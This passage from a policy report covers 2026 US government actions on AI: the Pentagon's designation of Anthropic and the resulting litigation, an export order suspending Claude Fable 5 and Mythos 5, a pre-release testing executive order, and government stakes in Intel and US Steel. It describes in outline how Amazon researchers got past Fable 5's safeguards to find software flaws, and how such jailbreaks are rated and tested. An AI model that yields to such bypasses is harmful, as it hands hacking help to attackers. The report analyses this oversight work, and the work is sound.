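The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the military. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of courts managing military AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

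In September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the law's key words broad dictionary meanings. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, they read "manipulate" as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as to "decline to grant or allow". On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it to deny its use. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on what the company does, not on its motives.

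The majority was not persuaded by the point that Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery, because the military needs new models as the technology improves, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas had raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be "totally different" in three months. In the ruling he wrote that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

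The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's every use of Claude. It is reasonable to worry that cancelling a contract would not be enough, because Claude might still reach the Pentagon inside another company's product. But Lin had noted that ordinary purchasing rules already include ways to keep out risky subcontractors, and that nobody had explained why those were inadequate.

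Anthropic complained that it had received no advance notice under section 4713. The majority answered that any error was harmless, because the department sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth confirmed his decision on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

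Congress gave the majority some support by writing "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one had "an adversary". But that change concerns who might cause the harm, and Henderson objects to how the majority defines the harm itself. That definition is so broad that it could cover a software company whose program stops working when a subscription expires. A secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but courts rarely reject such findings. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems better because it gives effect to the word "maliciously".

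### Why the courts disagreed about motive

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts reached opposite conclusions on the First Amendment after looking at largely the same events.

Katsas relied on the order of events, according to the long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Katsas treated Hegseth's insults as incidental to a business dispute. Henderson did not reach this question because she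 thought the statute settled the case.

This timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic's public campaign during the negotiations, which was the criticism Lin had in mind. Amodei refused the term and publicly explained why in the same statement on 26 February, so timing alone can't separate the effects of the refusal and the public criticism. Michael cited both in his memorandum, writing that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and grew further when it took the dispute to the press.

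The courts also applied the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when the evidence shows mixed motives. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial reason, and then made the government prove that it would have acted anyway.

The section 4713 designation remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major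 cases since 2018, though that is a small sample for a forecast.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon had lost an AI supplier before. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google's part in the project became public in March 2018, and several thousand employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated accepted international norms.

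The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Officials and some commentators accused Google of letting down its country, but the government didn't designate it a security risk or tell other contractors to avoid it. The Pentagon lost a skilled supplier and some time, but it could still do business with Google afterwards. Google removed its ban on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025.

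Google withdrew from a project, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay and restrict some uses. When a supplier leaves, the military knows about the gap and can fill it, but a supplier that stays and sets conditions may cause uncertainty later. This difference gives officials a reason to reject the conditions, but not to treat the supplier as a threat.

### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI planned to keep its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. The weapons limit relied heavily on existing law and department policy, which officials can change. After criticism, the company added more explicit wording on domestic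 surveillance.

Press reports in April described a similar compromise at Google. The company could state that its models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight. But it agreed to let the government use them for any lawful purpose and got no right to veto lawful operations.

On paper, these limits cover much the same subjects as Anthropic's. The main difference is that Anthropic's limits applied even to lawful uses, while its rivals' terms give the government more say over what the limits mean. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic lost. Technical safeguards could still be useful if they block forbidden tasks, whereas Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy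 on the military's systems. Outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI's safeguards work on classified networks.

Many employees sided with Anthropic. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Yet neither OpenAI nor Google gave up its Pentagon work. Google's employees had changed the company's decision in 2018, but the contract was small and few competitors wanted a large military business. By 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect a rival to replace it the same day.

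### What the designation cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The Pentagon agreement was a small part of this. Its $200 million, spread over two years, is at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the risk was that other companies might drop Claude to protect their own government contracts.

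More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. But Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the designation did not cripple the company. Lin's preliminary order of 26 March, which blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott, probably prevented much of the damage. Anthropic's forecast assumed that those measures would stay in force, so nobody can tell how accurate it would have been if they had.

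Other contractors had to work out whether their products contained anything made with Claude. Removing a chatbot is simple, but a company may not know which parts of a large program its employees wrote with Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and no clear guidance, and that some would have to redesign what they sold to the military. These groups supported Anthropic in court and had an interest in describing the harm as severe, but their point about uncertainty is convincing because Hegseth's public order was far broader than the formal designation.

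The Justice Department later narrowed the section 3252 designation in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a general tool to write software for a military system. If officials had said this in February, they would have spared many companies the trouble. The D.C. Circuit's decision then renewed the uncertainty under the other statute. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

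The harm to the military is harder to measure. It had to replace a model that Hegseth had praised days earlier, retrain the people who used it and test the substitutes. The loss was probably manageable, since by May eight companies had agreed to supply its classified networks. The ban was also incomplete. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was reportedly using Mythos by April, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its products.

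In return, the Pentagon removed a supplier whose terms it disliked and showed the others what might happen if they refused its own. It could have removed the supplier by cancelling the contract. The example may help officials in future negotiations, but it is not clear that they needed it, since Hegseth had said that the other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. The example could also make the military less safe. A company that knows its model is bad at telling soldiers from civilians now has a reason to keep quiet about it, and the Pentagon needs that information before it puts the model in a weapon.

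## Export orders and pre-release testing of AI models in 2026

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic affected military systems and the companies that supply them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and used export law to decide who in the world could use Anthropic's two newest models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order inviting AI companies to let the government test such models before release and disclaiming any power to license them.

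### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government told the company at 5.21 p.m. that Friday to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models.

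Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

The government had used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department regularly sends these letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, and often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter is quick because it goes to one company and takes effect at once. It also avoids a check on the department's judgement. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications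 but don't have to approve is-informed letters, according to House committee testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau (S&P Global, July 2026).

As written, the rule left Americans free to use both models, but American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Chicago was also barred from access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

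Access came back in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A few trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | US organisations on an approved list |
| From 1 July | The general public | Trusted partners |

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on the list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, which had been in force for 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms these dates and adds that the company was still coordinating with the government over which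 other partners could have Mythos 5. Officials therefore still had informal influence over access after the formal control ended.

### Why the government acted

In his letter, Lutnick expressed fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Even a small failure in those safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones.

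The administration also says that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, Axios reported. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. Officials have not published a record showing whether they asked the company to fix the problem before they sent the letter. This matters because a request would have been a much lighter measure.

Anthropic's tests weaken the case for the order. The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to older and less capable models, and many of them found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government could easily repeat the comparison. If the result holds, Chinese intelligence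 could already get the same help from a Chinese model.

Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's "own independent assessments" of risk and not on a phone call. He said the department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments, but he did not describe its findings on Fable 5. The only public account comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, and the changes Anthropic announced address only the behaviour in Amazon's report. This suggests that officials knew of nothing worse, though they may have had information they could not disclose.

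Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how to judge a "jailbreak", the usual name for a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

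According to Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government might reasonably weigh the criteria differently from a company that wants to keep selling its model, but a common scale would at least show where they disagree.

### Doubts about the legal authority

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

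Both grounds assume that using a model over the internet is an export. Fable 5's customers send text to a data centre and get text back, but they never receive the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that it lacks that power today. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, but the department's own opinions are harder to dismiss.

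The letter was also much broader than the danger it described. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. Officials could point out that a Chinese agent can pose as a customer from anywhere, but the same reasoning would justify worldwide licences for almost any online product a spy might want.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the department didn't need one for an is-informed letter. His answer may be right for the regulation on military intelligence, but it is less convincing for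 the 2018 law, which has its own procedure.

No court ruled on the Commerce Department's letter, so the department can send another like it without a precedent against it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The encryption dispute of the 1990s also ended without a final ruling. Judges had ruled against the government, but the government relaxed its rules before the appeals court could rehear the case.

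### What the shutdown gained and cost

The most direct gain was a better filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which was among the models that could find the same flaws, so the filter probably did little to stop an attacker. It also interrupts more programmers doing ordinary work.

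Anthropic's promises to the government are more valuable. The company will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas related to national security, let them test the safeguards as well, assign staff to help, supply computing power and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The order may have sped up these commitments, but it was probably not needed to secure them, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

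Amazon's report was about Fable 5, but the letter also immediately took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to defend their systems. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 too, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), and Axios reported that allied countries' cyber defences suffered. The letter would have avoided most of this harm to security if it had covered only Fable 5, or if it had included from the start the exemption for trusted partners that Lutnick granted two weeks later.

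The commercial damage is harder to see. Anthropic's revenue grew strongly in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable 5 returned, so customers did not leave in large numbers. But foreign customers learned that a letter to an American company could cut off a product they were using, without notice or explanation. After 1999, satellite buyers took years to move to suppliers free of American controls. A similar move by AI customers, such as a Frankfurt bank seeking a second supplier, would not show up in one quarter's sales.

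American customers may also face new demands. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a future order without a global shutdown, but would also require it to collect identity documents from very large numbers of people, most of whom use AI for routine tasks such as emails and spreadsheets.

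### The executive order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 was meant to give the government a more orderly way to deal with such models. In May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft a few hours before the ceremony because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared losing America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the final order set the limit at 30.

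The main part of the order, in the White House's text, works as follows:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models cross the threshold. Those are the covered frontier models.
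3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order does not specify how long must pass between the two releases, so a company could give its partners the model a day or three months before releasing it to the public.

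Before Trump shortened the window, the delay might have been expensive, because companies such as Anthropic earn most of their revenue from recent models. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the May draft, said the shorter window let companies take part without delaying their releases. That is plausible if government testers work while a company runs its own final tests, but less so if they find a problem late in the window.

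Companies can decline to take part in the program but can't refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of a technology policy group called the Abundance Institute, has written. The order lets the NSA share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. The label carries no duties under the order, and its importance depends on what other officials do with it.

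Labeling models rather than companies has a technical weakness, because an AI system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and on the computing power it can use. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had urged the White House in May to review developers instead. Unlike repeated testing, a single 30-day review would miss a model that scores below the threshold in June but crosses it in September after its developer gives it better tools.

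The order's section on testing ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before anyone can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The clause rules out such a requirement only under this section, and another clause preserves every power that departments already have under other laws. Commerce relied on one of those powers ten days later when it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence.

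### A framework that the public can't read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Officials previewed it for selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

In an August letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), a group of senators asked the administration for public standards on when it would limit access to a model. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that 28 organisations from the left and right made a similar request in September, writing that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share how it reviews models before wider release. In October, Conner asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security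 Institute regularly tests American models and publishes the results, so a ban on sharing them would deprive allies of useful warnings and remove an independent check on American officials.

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August. He did not say what he meant by access. The NSA could use a model through the company's ordinary service, run its own copy on government computers, or receive an unreleased version to test. A company could agree to the first without much worry, but running its own copy would let the NSA use the model in ways the developer can't observe.

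The NSA also has conflicting interests, as it did when it advised RSA on encryption, because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. When it tests a new model, it gets an early look at a hacking tool it may want for itself, and it might prefer that software makers not repair some of the flaws the model finds. The order partly addresses this by setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing flaws, but outsiders have no way to know how many flaws the NSA passes on.

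CAISI, which is part of NIST, has no intelligence operations to support, which makes it a more natural home for testing. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Yet the order gave the decision on covered models to the NSA and only asked the agencies in charge to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. Later that month Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. NIST published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any ban was incomplete. If CAISI published only the weaknesses of rival countries' models, its results would be of little use to an American hospital choosing between American models.

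The argument for using the NSA is that it has the skills and staff to test the best models for hacking ability. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency that does. CAISI's small budget gives this claim some support, though Congress could increase that budget. An obvious way to divide the work would be for the NSA to run the tests that need classified knowledge and for CAISI to run and publish the rest.

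### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. It showed the model to the government first and then, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and released the model to the public in July. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the episode showed officials were not singling out Anthropic, since the policy extended to other companies.

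Kessler came close to agreeing that a company has not really volunteered for a test if it expects an export letter for refusing. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

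The main difference between this arrangement and a proper licensing system is that it lacks protections for the companies. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a known date, and appeal a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic could do none of these things in June. According to Axios, OpenAI said that the reviews of its model were not sustainable. The administration avoided the word "licensing" because it feared slowing American companies, although unwritten rules can slow them more than written rules do.

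Reports in December suggest that the informal controls go further. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of much of it. He also reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause research on mathematics that might help break encryption. The NSA disputed such reports two days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Without published rules or decisions, outsiders cannot tell which account is correct.

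Critics also think that secrecy favours large companies. The coalition that wrote in September argues that companies that attended the preview can plan a release around the framework, while others can't. This disadvantages a start-up that is about to train its first powerful closed model and doesn't know whether the NSA will label it. Most other developers are less affected, because few small companies can build a model near the threshold. The best-informed companies have also had the longest delays so far.

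The treatment of open-weight models is a bigger problem. In August the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include these models. Officials may not want to discourage American developers from competing with free Chinese models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes that competition as a growing concern in Washington. But open-weight models most need testing before release, because nobody can switch them off afterwards, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 in June, or send their dangerous requests to a safer model.

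### The case for secrecy and early testing

Some secrecy is necessary. If developers could read the benchmark, they could train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its dangerous abilities. Publishing the tests might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which attacks it considers possible.

Encryption provides a better argument for temporary secrecy. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind some encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Announcing such progress also gives attackers a reason to try the same thing before anyone has replaced the vulnerable systems. The secret held for months, and then the NSA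 published a warning and instructions for companies, which is how temporary secrecy should work.

Officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the review procedure. They could set out who must consult whom, how long a review may take, what kinds of models it covers, whether a developer will get written reasons, and how it can object. Britain's AI Security Institute already reports how far models get in simulated attacks without explaining how to carry them out.

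The case for early testing itself is strong. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO* (2026) describes it as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. A month's notice gives rural hospitals and local utilities some time to repair software before criminals get a similar model. These are among the organisations the order is meant to help, and they can't afford to find software flaws alone.

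Testing before release can miss weaknesses, however. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups joined its own staff in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within three days of the release. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible. If so, a government that shut down models over every new jailbreak would stop almost all of them. Relying on a single test before release would also miss most of the problems. Officials need a quick way to judge how serious a weakness is when someone finds it after release.

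### Who should be able to block a release

In its statement criticising the June order, Anthropic also said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This position is partly commercial, because equal rules would also bind its competitors, but the criticism of the June order is valid without it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made much the same complaint about governing through private letters.

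Congress could confirm the power that Commerce claimed by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle whether export law can reach a foreigner who uses an American model over the internet. Giving Commerce that authority would not in itself settle what officials have to prove before they use it, or whether they can cut off a Canadian customer because of a danger from China. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right about regulation in general, but the June order suffered from a lack of rules that limit officials, as opposed to rules that burden companies.

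The longer officials want to stop a model, the more proof they should need. In an emergency, a senior official should be able to order a pause of a few days based on a credible report, because a serious flaw can do damage before a judge is available. To keep a model off the market for weeks, the government should have to present technical evidence to a court, in private if the evidence is secret. Inventors under secrecy orders already have similar protection, through a yearly review and a right of appeal.

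The evidence should also include a comparison of the model with what is already available. A court reviewing the June order this way would have asked whether Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, gave a foreign intelligence service anything it could not get from Kimi K2.7. If CAISI had shown that it did, Anthropic would have had a weak case for keeping the model online. The court could have restored the model within days if CAISI had reached the same result as Anthropic, and foreign customers could have read the reasons for the decision.

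## Government shareholdings in strategic firms

A shareholding makes the government a lasting part-owner of a company, whereas an export order or a safety test gives officials power over one product at a time. Until the summer of 2025, the United States rarely took shares in companies outside a crisis. That August it agreed to take almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and in 2026 President Trump and OpenAI discussed giving the public shares in frontier AI firms.

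### What shares let a state do

Shareholders elect a company's board and vote on major decisions such as mergers. They also profit from dividends or a rising share price if the company does well. When a government buys shares, it signals to banks and customers that it wants the company to survive.

An investor with 10 per cent of the votes can't block much alone, and has no automatic right to a board seat or to confidential plans. Powers beyond those that come with the shares need a separate agreement. A golden share is a small holding, sometimes a single share, that carries special rights such as a veto or a board seat.

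Officials can get some of the same results by contract, for example by paying a company to keep a factory open. But a contract covers only what was anticipated when it was written, whereas the votes or vetoes that come with shares can also apply to unforeseen decisions. This makes shares useful to a state that doesn't yet know what it will need, but it also makes them risky for the company.

### The Intel deal

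Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade. Intel says it is the only company that both develops and makes leading-edge processors in the United States. The US government had awarded Intel large grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to build American factories, but had paid out only $2.2 billion.

In early August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed, based on court documents that WIRED had reported. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes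 record that the proposed terms were not attractive to the company. Two days later the directors approved a deal.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed for investors, sets out the main terms:

- The government would pay Intel $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.
- In return it would get up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, which was below the market price.
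- Intel put 158.7 million of those shares in escrow, to release as the Secure Enclave money arrived. If some of the money never came, the government would still get half of the remaining shares for nothing.
- For five years the government could buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business fell below 51 per cent.
- The government could not sell any shares for a year.

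The government's Intel shares carry votes, but the Commerce Department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the shares would carry no votes. The department can vote freely on proposals that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to keep the agreement, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The last exception could cover many proposals, such as one from shareholders to stop military work. The government got no board seat and no right to inside information.

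The government also gave up some control in exchange for a financial interest in Intel. The agreement ended most of Intel's obligations under its CHIPS grant and cancelled the government's right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. Officials can no longer hold back grant money if Intel does not build what it promised. The option to buy more shares is the term most clearly aimed at security, because it makes selling the factories expensive for Intel's other shareholders.

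Trump announced that the United States had paid nothing for its Intel shares. That is accurate if Intel would have received all of the government's money anyway, but some of it depended on Intel's progress. Existing shareholders were left with a smaller share of the company in return for money it had already been awarded, though the money came sooner and with fewer conditions.

### Intel since the deal

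The government's Intel shares rose a great deal and then lost most of the gain. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, puts the full holding at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. Trump said in July that the country had made "60 or $70 billion", but the gain was about $52 billion at its peak and $15.5 billion by November. The government could not have sold at the peak, because the ban on sales lasted until at least late August.

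Government support probably helped Intel. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby), Sebastian Mallaby cites a press report that Lutnick asked technology leaders, including Apple's Tim Cook and Elon Musk, to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Nvidia also bought $5 billion of Intel shares. But investors were enthusiastic about chip companies in general. Arm and Marvell reached record prices in June too, and then fell by 60 and 55 per cent. By the summer Intel had risen far more than the main index of chip shares, so the general boom can't explain all of its rise. Nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the government.

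Intel's share price is only an indirect measure of security. A high price lets Intel raise money for factories more cheaply, but the United States becomes less dependent on Taiwan only if Intel makes advanced chips that customers want. Mallaby points out that the government could have helped Intel without owning any of it. Lutnick's phone calls, for example, did not require a shareholding.

Intel told investors that the deal might also cause problems abroad, where it made 76 per cent of its sales in 2024. Foreign governments might apply their subsidy laws to a company partly owned by the US government. Intel warned that Congress or a court might later find the deal unauthorised.

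An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in April 2026. He argues that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the directors did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Shapiro's remarks are good evidence of pressure, but they don't show what the government would have done if Intel had refused. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

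### The golden share in US Steel

Two months before the Intel deal, the government took more control of US Steel without making an ordinary investment in it. President Biden had blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying the company, citing national security. Trump allowed the $14.9 billion purchase in June 2025 on condition that the government receive a golden share. The Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* describes the share as giving the government control over the company's business decisions with "no direct financial stake".

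The golden share lets the president appoint one director. US Steel also needs the government's consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants early. These rights are consistent with the concern that a foreign owner might run down American steelmaking, and they would still apply if US Steel lost most of its value.

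The government soon used its influence. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. Lutnick objected, and the company reversed its decision. Keeping the plant running preserved some capacity, but the effect on security is unclear because nobody published an assessment of whether the armed forces needed it. Congress or the public might accept a government veto for emergencies, but the government can easily come to use it to block unpopular business decisions.

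### About forty companies

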